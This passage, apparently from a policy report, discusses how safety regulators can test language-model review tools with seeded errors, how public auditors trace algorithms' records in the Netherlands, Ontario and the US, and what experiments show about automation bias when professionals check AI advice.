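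Staff can start by testing the tool on past dockets, the official files of earlier applications. They give it only what the applicant first submitted, because it might retrieve the reviewers' questions from later correspondence. They then count how many of the reviewers' concerns the tool also raises. Many dockets are public and may be in the model's training data, so unpublished files make a fairer test. When the tool raises a problem that the original reviewers did not, an expert has to decide whether it is a false alarm or a real flaw that they missed.

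Past files may contain few examples of the most dangerous errors, so staff should plant some. The trials so far suggest what to include.

| Seeded change | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Give a safety limit as the top of the operating range | Gordian did not always distinguish the two |
| Change a leak rate from 5,500 to 10,500 in one chapter | The GPT-4o tool in Idaho made this error |
| Add a cooling system from another type of reactor | The same tool did this too |
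| Delete a table that supports a conclusion | Software that cannot read tables may not register the loss |
| Replace an analysis with an older version | Citations to it would still lead to a real document |

Staff should also run the tool on an unaltered copy of each altered file so that they can count false alarms. If the tool catches all 59 swapped limits in a test, the regulator can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of such swaps. Staff should spread the planted errors across many documents and reactor types, because 59 copies of one mistake in one file are little more than a single test.

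Staff can alter the inputs to check whether the tool is using them. If they change the leak rate from 5,500 to 4,800 in every source document, the tool's answer should change too. If it still gives 5,500, it is relying on the model's memory or an old copy. Reordering the files or rewording a question should not change the tool's findings. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a medical study in which small changes in wording reduced models' accuracy by up to 38%.

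Staff should also run the tool several times on each file. A tool that catches 80% of seeded errors may catch each error in eight runs out of ten, or it may catch the same 80 out of 100 errors every time. Pooling three independent runs would cut the misses to about 1% of the errors in the first case, but would still miss the same 20 errors in the second.

A specialist checks citations by reading the passages cited for a random sample of the tool's claims. Each passage must support the whole claim, including the units and whether a number is a limit or a normal value. Another group of reviewers could work through the same files with only a checklist of common errors, the cheaper alternative that Graydon and Lehman describe. Comparing the results would show whether the tool does better.

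These results can become outdated quickly. Sinha Roy and colleagues issued their report less than five weeks before Microsoft was due to retire GPT-4o from its government cloud. As with Elsa, a regulator should therefore repeat the test after every change of model, instructions or search settings. Keeping some seeded files secret would stop suppliers from tuning the tool to pass the test.

### From test files to live applications

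Seeded tests cover only the kinds of error that staff think to plant, and past dockets may not resemble new designs. The Idaho draft's description of an unusual reactor included features of other reactors. A tool that does well on files from conventional plants could make similar mistakes when it assesses a novel reactor.

A tool's catch rate could also fall once applicants use it themselves. If an applicant checks its draft with the same model and corrects every error found, the errors left in its application will mostly be ones the model misses. A tool that caught 90 of 100 seeded errors in a test might then catch hardly any of the errors left in a live application.

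Errors are also rarer in live files than in test files, so most of the tool's warnings may be false, as with the flags on dangerous sites. Reviewers may start to ignore the tool, or automation bias may lead them to take the absence of a warning as proof that a section is sound. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) argues that agencies must design their processes so that staff actually review a model's output. A benchmark of the model alone cannot test whether they do.

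Trying the tool alongside ordinary reviews would give better evidence. For several months, reviewers would record their own findings on live applications before seeing the tool's output. Staff would then count the serious problems that only the reviewers found and those that only the tool found. Problems discovered later, during construction or inspection, would help show what both had missed.

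## What auditors find when they trace an algorithm's data and records

Trials alongside ordinary reviews can show how often a tool misses problems, but not how it produced a particular answer. If a board member doubts a figure months after the vote, someone has to trace it back through the regulator's records. Government auditors have been examining such records for several years, mostly at bodies that do not regulate safety, and often find them incomplete. In Ontario, they found that serious errors had been well recorded but had hardly affected what the province bought.

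### Tracing one sentence back to its source

Suppose a reviewer uses a language model that answers from the regulator's documents, and takes from it the sentence "Operators reported 4 failures of the relief valve in 2,000 tests" for a board paper. An auditor traces the sentence's data lineage by working back from it to the technician who tested the valve.

| Step, working back | Record the auditor needs | What nobody can establish without it |
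|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the paper | Earlier drafts, with names and dates | Whether the tool or a person wrote the figure |
| Output log | The tool's full answer, with the time and the user | Whether someone cut a warning from the answer |
| Model version | The exact version that answered | Whether a repeat run would test the same software |
| Instructions and settings | The reviewer's question, the developers' built-in instructions and the search limits | Whether the wording or the limits excluded some failures |
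| Retrieved passages or input data | A copy of what the model received | Whether the figure came from a document at all |
| Transformations | A log of every merge, deletion and correction | How the raw entries became 2,000 tests |
| Original measurement | The technician's entry, the test procedure and the name of the firm that supplied them | What the plant counted as a failure |

Suppose the operators' files hold 2,046 entries, and the log of transformations shows that an analyst deleted 46 of them as duplicates. The auditor checks the deleted entries against the technicians' records and finds that three were real failures, on valves tested twice in one day. The true count is 7 failures in 2,003 tests, which raises the risk from 2 to 3.5 accidents per million plant-years. That is still below the replacement threshold of ten, so the error does not undermine the board's decision. Without the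 log, the auditor would know only that 46 entries were missing.

Tracing a sentence back to its sources cannot reveal evidence that was left out. Financial auditors face the same problem, so they also work forwards, from invoices to the accounts. Here the auditor could pick 20 valve failures from the plants' maintenance logs and check whether the regulator's count includes each one.

If the output log is missing, the auditor can rerun the same version of the model with the same question and passages. But a language model's answers vary between runs, so a rerun can indicate the tool's typical output but can't establish which output the reviewer received.

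The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) plans to keep its staff's generative AI prompts and outputs for seven days and then destroy them automatically. Staff must first move any official records to a proper recordkeeping system. The policy also applies to the FAA. It may not be final, because the published text still gives the effective date as "July XX, 2026".

Deleting casual chats is sensible, since few have lasting value and some contain sensitive data. But if a reviewer asks about the valve on 1 March and the board votes on 20 March, the question and answer will be gone by the vote unless the reviewer realised within a week that they would matter. It would be safer for the software to save every exchange that staff use in a safety document.

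Staff may also use tools that the organisation does not log. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that the one approved chatbot accounted for only 6% of provincial staff's use of generative AI websites between April and August 2025. The ministry in charge could see which other sites staff visited but did not monitor what they did there. Nobody could trace text back to one of those sites unless the employee had kept a copy. The ministry says it has since blocked high-risk sites.

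### When the supplier does not disclose its training data

A regulator that buys access to a language model usually can't see the text the supplier trained it on. This matters most when the figure in the answer doesn't appear in the retrieved passages. The model might have taken "4 failures" from an old report in its training data or from a report on a different valve, or it might have made the number up. The regulator couldn't tell which from its own files.

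The regulator can still record the model version, the instructions, the passages and the answer. It can also require board papers to cite a supporting document from its own files for every fact. An auditor then reads the cited passage, and the sentence fails the check if the passage does not support it, whatever the training data contained.

This rule does not help with omissions. If the model receives twelve reports of fractured implants and mentions five, auditors will not find in any log how its training influenced that choice. They could instead give the model sets of reports that experts have already ranked by seriousness, and measure how often it leaves out the most serious ones.

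Disclosing a language model's training data would help auditors less with tracing its answers than with checking whether the data included the files that staff planned to test it on. The valve failure rate is calculated from a list of test results, so anyone who corrects a result can correct the rate. A language model's answer can't be traced to a list like this, because training uses an enormous collection of text to adjust billions of numbers in the model.

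### How public auditors examine an algorithm

National audit offices check the work of government and usually report to parliament. The offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a white paper for public auditors, because there was little guidance on the subject. They based it on scientific research, audits of ordinary software and pilot audits of machine learning, according to the *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* from Germany's audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof. The joint paper includes a catalogue to guide auditors' work.

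The UK National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* lists some of the problems that the white paper identifies. Developers may concentrate on improving a numerical score and neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness. They also rarely own the model within the decision process, and the owners may not tell them what is needed. For example, the completeness tool's developers might raise its overall score by making it better at finding organisation charts if nobody has told them that fire analyses matter far more.

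The five audit offices and their Brazilian counterpart have since produced a new catalogue with a tool for collecting evidence. The National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool* describes checklists for each stage of a system's life, including change control and monitoring in live use.

The American counterpart, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework*, is organised around four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Each recommended practice under governance comes with questions that auditors answer by collecting and reviewing documents, then interviewing the people involved. To check a system's specification, for example, they compare the agency's goals with the technical requirements and test plans, and look for assumptions built into the design. They then ask managers, developers and subject experts whether the specification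 fits those goals. For purchased software, they check whether the agency has determined that the information exchanged with the supplier is complete, accurate and valid.

GAO published the framework in June 2021, before chatbots were widely used. *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing AI algorithms* proposes a newer framework for national audit offices that accounts for language models, and identifies a gap in existing audit processes.

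Since 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit has applied its own framework to algorithms in use. *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, by two of its auditors, van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, describes the steps. The auditors first rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and then rate the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control normally means a high risk, but the auditors can lower the rating because of the context or other safeguards. For instance, unlogged changes to the valve calculator would pose less risk if an engineer also worked out every result by hand. Finally, the auditors decide whether the algorithm meets the framework's requirements and whether to report a shortcoming to the minister.

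Auditors base the ratings on documents and interviews. A good rating is therefore evidence that an organisation controls its algorithm, but it does not measure how often the algorithm's outputs are wrong.

### Nine Dutch algorithms, then 433 systems

*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) found that six of the nine algorithms failed at least one of the basic requirements. The auditors had chosen algorithms with a high risk of irresponsible use and a large effect on citizens or businesses, so the results do not mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

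Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. This common weakness in computer security can make a lineage trace unreliable. If anyone in a regulator could have changed the weights in a ranking score, a document describing the weights in March doesn't prove that the software used those weights at the time.

The migration service and the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office could not independently verify that its algorithm assessed passport photo quality correctly. A safety regulator would be in the same position if it bought a risk score it could not test.

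The system most relevant to safety, which helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive, met all the requirements in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). It makes some of these decisions automatically, so an organisation can automate safety decisions and still keep adequate records and controls.

The auditors also warned that switching an algorithm off has risks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. A regulator that finds gaps in a tool's records should therefore compare the tool with whatever would replace it.

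Two years later the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations what AI they used or had used. All of them replied, according to the court's Dutch-language report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. They listed 433 systems, of which 167 were still experiments. The court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that the organisations had not weighed benefits against risks for more than half the systems. For 35% of the systems in use, nobody knew whether they were performing as expected, in some cases because the organisation had set no goals in advance.

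Organisations said that 82 of the 141 systems they had stopped using had performed as expected or better. These self-assessments may be too favourable, and so may some of the other figures. Most organisations classified most of their systems as minimal risk, and the court found that they had an incentive to do so because European law sets more requirements for systems with a higher classification.

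Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen write that the audits have led organisations to document their data processing much better. They are describing the effects of their own employer's work, but organisations plausibly do document more when they expect to be audited. This can take considerable effort. One organisation was trying to finish more than 50 data protection assessments with a small team.

### Errors on file in Ontario

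The most detailed recent audit concerns AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and write notes for the patient's record. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 suppliers that doctors and other health professionals can buy them from. A wrong note can lead to harmful treatment, so this audit is closer to safety regulation than most public-sector audits are.

Supply Ontario gave each bidder the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with the recordings. The Auditor General of Ontario later read their comments.

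| Problem in the notes | Approved products affected |
|---|---|
| Named a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Included invented content, such as "no masses found" | 9 of 20 |
| Missed key details about mental health in at least one test | 17 of 20 |
| Missed such details in both tests | 6 of 20 |

Two consultations are too few to estimate any one product's error rate. Suppliers also produced the notes on their own premises. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result. If so, the products may be less accurate in ordinary use than in the test.

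The evaluators had recorded these errors before the province approved the suppliers. The errors made little difference because accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 available points, compared with 159 for a business presence in Ontario. The pass mark was 371, and no criterion had its own minimum. A product with no points for accuracy, security or control of bias could still have scored 437.

An auditor who only checked that test records existed would have found nothing wrong. Auditors also need to ask what result would have led the buyer to reject the product. A non-specialist board can ask the same question before a purchase.

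Eleven of the 20 suppliers had not provided an independent security report or certificate, and five had not provided the required assessments of threats and privacy. The province relied largely on suppliers' own declarations. Guidelines instructed doctors to review the notes, but the software did not make them confirm that they had, so the record may not show whether anyone checked a note.

The same audit covered a facial recognition service for confirming people's identity online. One of the supplier's tests used only 214 people, which the supplier said in its report was too few. If 11 of them belonged to one ethnic group and the software accepted all 11, the true rejection rate for that group could still be as high as 24%, at a 95% confidence level. The ministry had not challenged the supplier's reports.

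### Other recent audits

The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs warned about generative AI in the department's large health service before finishing a review. According to FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*, the service had no formal process to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. A doctor who notices an invented detail in an AI-generated summary can correct it, but without a formal process, other hospitals may never hear about the problem.

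IDM's *ATO's AI Governance Falls Short, Audit Reveals* reports that Australia's federal auditors found the tax office's arrangements for adopting AI only partly effective. The office had 43 AI models in production. Before that audit, Information Age's *Govt agencies ramp up AI but no policies in place* reported that fewer than 65% of the federal bodies using AI had internal policies on its use, and only 27% had policies on assurance. The Bureau of Meteorology, which issues storm and flood warnings, was among those without policies on AI use.

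General computer controls are a common weakness in Australia, as in the Netherlands. In the Australian National Audit Office's *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities*, 71% of findings for 2025-26 concerned IT controls. These findings cover all kinds of software, but a regulator that cannot control access to its accounts system is unlikely to do better with an AI tool.

Some audits look at whole governments instead of particular systems. In March 2026, twelve European audit offices finished a joint audit of their governments' readiness for AI, according to SAI Israel (2026), the Israeli office that coordinated it.

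None of these audits examined a tool that a nuclear, aviation or medicines regulator uses in its own safety decisions. GAO's 2016 review of FDA's import screening examined such a tool, but it was a ranking score, not a language model. The NRC Office of the Inspector General has listed planning for AI and assessing its impact among the NRC's main challenges for fiscal 2026, so an audit of the agency's tools may follow.

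### Which tools have to leave a record

Britain, Canada and the United States each require some public bodies to document their algorithms. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for publicly describing a tool's purpose, its data and people's role in the decision. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly, so it can cover a tool that doesn't make the final decision. Central government departments must use it, as must arm's-length bodies that provide public services or deal with the public. That probably includes the medicines regulator, but a nuclear regulator, which deals mainly with operators, could more easily argue that it is not covered.

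Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal bodies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which GAO describes as a questionnaire for assessing a system's risks and level of impact, before they put a system into use. The directive covers systems that assist or replace an official's judgement in decisions that affect a client's rights or interests. It would probably cover a tool that recommended whether to grant a nuclear licence, but might not cover one that only finds old documents for a reviewer.

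US rules come from an April 2025 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* explains that AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact and monitor them, among other practices. According to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, agencies had 365 days to document these practices and must publish any waiver.

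| | British standard | Canadian directive | US rules for high-impact AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main record | Public description of the tool | Impact assessment before use | Test results, impact assessment and monitoring |
| Advisory tools | Yes, if they significantly influence a decision | Yes, if they assist a decision about a client | Only if the output is a principal basis for the decision |
| Simple rules without AI | Yes | Yes | Not if the agency classes the tool as something other than AI |
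| Safety regulators | Some, depending on their contact with the public | Federal ones, probably | Yes, including the FAA |

The American test leaves the most room for judgement. OMB is concerned about risks when agencies use AI to "inform, influence, decide, or execute" a decision, according to Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says*, so a tool is not exempt just because a person signs. But an agency could say that its reviewers base their decisions on the original documents and use the summary only for convenience. Whether that is true may depend on how careful and how rushed the reviewer is, even when the tool is the same. The Dutch experience suggests that agencies will tend to choose the lower classification when they do the classifying themselves.

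In FDA's import screening, a low score lets a shipment into the country without further review, so the score seems to be a principal basis for a safety decision. But FDA records the system as not using AI, so rules written for AI don't apply to it. The Dutch auditors avoid this gap because their framework covers simple rules as well as machine learning.

The US Department of Transportation's definition of high-impact AI expressly includes effects on health, safety and critical infrastructure. A qualified employee must review and validate any AI results used for a final action document. The department's chief AI officer approves new and high-impact uses elsewhere in the department but delegates that power for the FAA, which has independent legal authority. The FAA could therefore be judging its own tools, although the chief AI officer must audit compliance with the policy every year.

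### Does publication bring scrutiny?

Supporters of public registers hope that outsiders will notice problems if they know which algorithms a government uses. This can work only if the registers are reasonably complete, and several are not. Only 5% of the 433 Dutch systems, or about 22, were in the national Algorithm Register. Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op Rapportage AI- en Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025) reports that the Dutch cabinet conceded in August 2025 that registration was still too slow.

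IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports that all ten agencies auditors examined for AI use in New South Wales, Australia, kept a register, but that some of their AI use was not in any inventory. The US Small Business Administration published none of the AI inventories that federal rules required for 2021 to 2024. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the agency published its first inventory, with seven entries, in March 2026.

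The NRC's entries include no data sources or test results, so a reader could not tell from them whether its chatbot's answers are right. To trace the sentence about the valve, an auditor needs the record of a specific answer on a specific day, which a general description cannot replace.

People outside government use these disclosures. A FedScoop reporter got an NRC official to explain why the agency's list was so short. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, counted a 148% rise in FDA's reported AI uses between 2024 and 2025, according to BioPharma Dive. Some of that rise could come from fuller reporting. A website from the Australian National University's cybernetics school collects agencies' AI statements, including one from ANAO, and marks wording that agencies took from a template.

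These readers have found short lists, growing lists and copied phrases. Their scrutiny shows how openly agencies report, and it may embarrass some into reporting more. But they can't check the tools' accuracy without outputs to compare with the facts. Auditors found the errors in Ontario because they could read the evaluators' comments, and they found the 433 Dutch systems by asking every organisation directly.

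Registers still help auditors, who have to know a system exists before they can choose to examine it. GAO made a similar point about the Small Business Administration, saying that unreported uses hinder oversight by Congress and the public. A register also costs far less than an audit, so it can cover hundreds of systems when auditors have time to examine only nine.

### Secrecy and access for auditors

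Agencies have good reasons to withhold some details. Publication could let firms game a score, help an attacker learn how a tool searches nuclear security files, or reveal suppliers' methods to competitors. GAO accepts that agencies should consider privacy, national security, law enforcement and developers' intellectual property when deciding what to publish.

These objections apply much more to publication than to audit. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to be evaluated systematically and independently, whether or not it is transparent. Auditability depends on conditions such as documentation, traceable data and access to logs. A regulator could therefore publish a score's purpose, the kinds of data behind it and its overall error rate, and let an auditor bound by confidentiality examine the weights and individual results.

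Auditors can trace an algorithm's data and records only if they have access to them, and a supplier may hold records that the regulator never obtained. GAO advises agencies to write access to data, models and parameters into their contracts so that they can oversee and audit what they buy. Most suppliers of language models would probably refuse to hand over the training data or the model itself. A regulator has a better chance of obtaining logs of its own staff's use, notice of each new version, the supplier's test results and permission for auditors to run their own tests.

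The regulator needs these terms before it signs, because it loses much of its bargaining power once staff depend on the tool. The terms should also specify how long the supplier keeps the logs, since an auditor may need them a year later and the supplier might otherwise delete them after 30 days.

Confidential audits also require the public to trust a conclusion without seeing all the evidence. Auditors can reduce this problem by publishing their criteria, the number of cases they checked and the errors they found, with names and sensitive details removed. The Ontario report does not name the suppliers, but it gives the scoring weights and the number of products with each kind of error, so readers can see why the purchase was a poor one.

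## Experiments on people checking algorithmic advice

An auditor with complete logs can tell that a reviewer saw a tool's answer before deciding, but not what the reviewer would have decided without it. Experimenters can estimate this by giving advice to some people and withholding it from others. In the trials closest to a regulator's work, wrong advice misled many doctors, while personnel managers and bankers ignored advice that would have earned them money.

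### How to measure the effect of wrong advice

In a hypothetical experiment, engineers judge whether risk estimates for relief valves are sound. The experimenters know the right answer to each case. They randomly assign engineers to work alone or with software advice, and deliberately make some of the advice wrong.

| Advice | Correct decisions per 100 (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| Correct | 90 |
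| Wrong | 45 |

When people receive wrong advice, 55 in 100 decisions are wrong, but 30 would have been wrong without it, so the advice caused 25 of the errors. To work out that number, an experimenter needs a comparison group that gets no advice.

Correct advice prevented 20 mistakes per 100 decisions, so the software can improve average accuracy even if automation bias is strong. In this example it does so unless more than 44% of the advice is wrong. That calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a mistake caused by wrong advice does ten times as much harm as one that correct advice would have prevented, the limit falls to about 7%.

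### Doctors who received flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

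Doctors who received error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed recommendations in three of six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% interval 8 to 20). The loss on the cases with flawed advice was probably about 28 points, assuming that advice did not affect the other three. Every doctor had access to AI advice, so the trial does not show how much worse flawed advice was than none.

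*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists were even more vulnerable. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
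|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the second kind of case wrong, so a regulator can't assume its senior reviewers will catch a tool's errors.

Other experiments did compare wrong advice with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, who were significantly less accurate with wrong advice than with none. Correct advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as likely, which must refer to the odds unless fewer than one in ten professionals were right without advice. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, whose performance fell by 19 points when they used AI for work beyond its abilities. A licensing review is probably more like consultants' work than like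 reading a mammogram.

Some trials found no effect. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some of their 50 doctors access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, these doctors scored 76% and the others 74%. The doctors with access took 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for the others. Chance could explain both differences. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The doctors who had access missed most of this possible improvement, either because they did not ask the right questions or because they did not accept the answers.

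*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics. The researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, which the researchers consider compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt its content. It is weaker evidence about automation bias, because nobody planted errors in the chatbot's output. The notes could also have looked alike because the chatbot and the doctors usually agreed.

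### Professionals who ignored good advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they picked people who had done well.

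One group had no AI. A second got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the biased one, and they did not follow either very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Participants with AI advice earned no more than the group without it, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

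Although the biased AI only weakly influenced individual choices, it changed the overall pattern. Professionals without AI tended to favour women, while those with the biased AI tended to favour men. An agency that tracked only how often its staff overrode the tool would have seen frequent overrides and missed this shift.

The centre's summaries emphasise different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that people largely ignored the AI, while EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that they were equally likely to follow it whether or not it was fair. A board member who read only the later summary might think that staff accept whatever the software recommends.

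Gaudeul and colleagues cite a set of earlier Dutch experiments on judging teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert, and a later version with civil servants also showed no automation bias. The experiments compared deference to algorithms with deference to human experts, so they don't rule out that people defer too much to both.

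In one of the Dutch experiments, people were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The civil servants did not do this, possibly because a recent scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm had made them wary. *‘Just like I thought’* found a related tendency in Dutch police officers, who followed a mock policing tool when it agreed with their professional judgement.

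These results are easier to reconcile with the medical trials if people defer to software mainly when they have no firm view of their own. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject find algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate. This aversion is strongest among highly trained experts. But the mammogram results show that experts can also defer far too much, so a regulator needs to measure both tendencies.

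To judge reviewers' scepticism, an assessor needs to know the direction of their overrides as well as the number. If reviewers override 40 of 400 risk estimates and 38 of those overrides lower the estimated risk, they may be accepting reassuring estimates and questioning mainly the alarming ones.

### A trial of document review

The closest recent counterpart to checking a licence application comes from debt cases in Los Angeles. If a debtor does not respond to a claim, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. Staff attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each case, which is about 55 pages long. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a judgment after staff checked the paperwork without AI, and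 found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented the judgment.

They then built a tool in which a language model assesses each requirement and highlights the supporting quotation or table in the original file. In a randomised trial with 66 law students, those with the tool were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest for requirements that took a lot of searching, where errors fell by up to 62% and time by up to 34%.

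The students had more time and resources than court staff. Worledge and colleagues consider that a conservative test, because hurried staff have more to gain from help. But hurried staff may also skip the quotations and so miss more of the tool's mistakes.

Worledge and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints with different kinds of AI help. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality, so regulators have reason to test AI summaries before assuming they save time.

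Omissions are harder for reviewers to find than false statements, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that reviewers can find them only by redoing the work. That seems right for a free-form summary of a safety case. But when a tool lists evidence beside a fixed set of requirements, a reviewer can see which requirements have none and search only for the missing evidence.

*For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, although omissions were especially hard to spot. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which would add up to an hour and a half a day for someone with 20 consultations.

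### What an explanation lets a reviewer check

Suppliers often offer explanations as the answer to automation bias. The word covers very different things, as the valve estimate shows.

| Explanation | Example | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| How the model works | The formula multiplies the failure rate, the demand on the valve and the chance that other safeguards fail | Whether the formula leaves something out |
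| Reasons for one output | "The risk is low because the valve rarely failed in tests" | Whether the reasoning is plausible |
| Link to the source | The page of the test log that records four failures | Whether the log supports the figure |

Explaining an output can raise people's accuracy without helping them reject wrong outputs. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the rest had advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. Those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation were 5 points more accurate than those who worked alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

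Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helped doctors identify its errors, but their figures give this little support. When the model was wrong, doctors who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Doctors who saw only the diagnosis and a short text did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the text was correct. Part of the advantage of showing the reasoning came from the model's own accuracy, which was 80% when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. When the researchers kept only cases in which the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference.

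Giving doctors a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a brief justification, did more harm. They agreed with the model's wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested ten forms of assistance at Google DeepMind. People recruited online judged whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. The researchers focused on sentences their fact-checking AI was unsure about. Showing people only search results and quotations helped them when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Showing the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence led people to rely on it too much.

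### When checking costs less than redoing the work

These results are consistent with the idea that an explanation helps people reject wrong outputs when it makes checking them less work than redoing the task. For example, a reviewer given a fluent paragraph about why a valve is safe still has to find the test log, whereas a link to the right page of the log lets them check the claim directly.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) puts numbers on the trade-off in an experiment with an AI reviewer. Looking up one line of a company's accounts counts as 3 minutes of work, and an error that escapes costs 10 hours. Checking all nine relevant lines takes 27 minutes, so it pays if the chance of an error is above

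27 ÷ 600 = 4.5%

With a single lookup, the reviewer caught 32% of the faulty drafts. The 3 minutes this takes are worthwhile if more than about 1.6% of drafts are faulty. If an explanation always directed the reviewer to the faulty line, one lookup would be as effective as nine, and the threshold would fall to 0.5%. The AI reviewer checked more when told to expect more errors, though not in the pattern the theory predicts. The experiment provides no direct evidence about people.

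Vasconcelos and colleagues, whom Jain and colleagues cite, tested the idea on people solving mazes with a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. The court trial is consistent with this, since the tool helped most where searching by hand took longest. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to corroborate.

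DeepMind found that as people became better at fact-checking with practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the more leading forms of assistance became harmful. This complicates the idea, but could still fit it if experienced people could find the evidence almost as quickly themselves. In either case, a regulator should repeat its tests with staff who have used a tool for months, as results from their first week may not last.

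### The case for simple models

A model simple enough to read avoids some of the problems with explanations. Anyone with a calculator can check the valve formula, and a board member can ask why it treats the other safeguards as independent. A simple model can also be nearly as accurate as a complex one, as the comparison of rules for targeting OSHA inspections showed.

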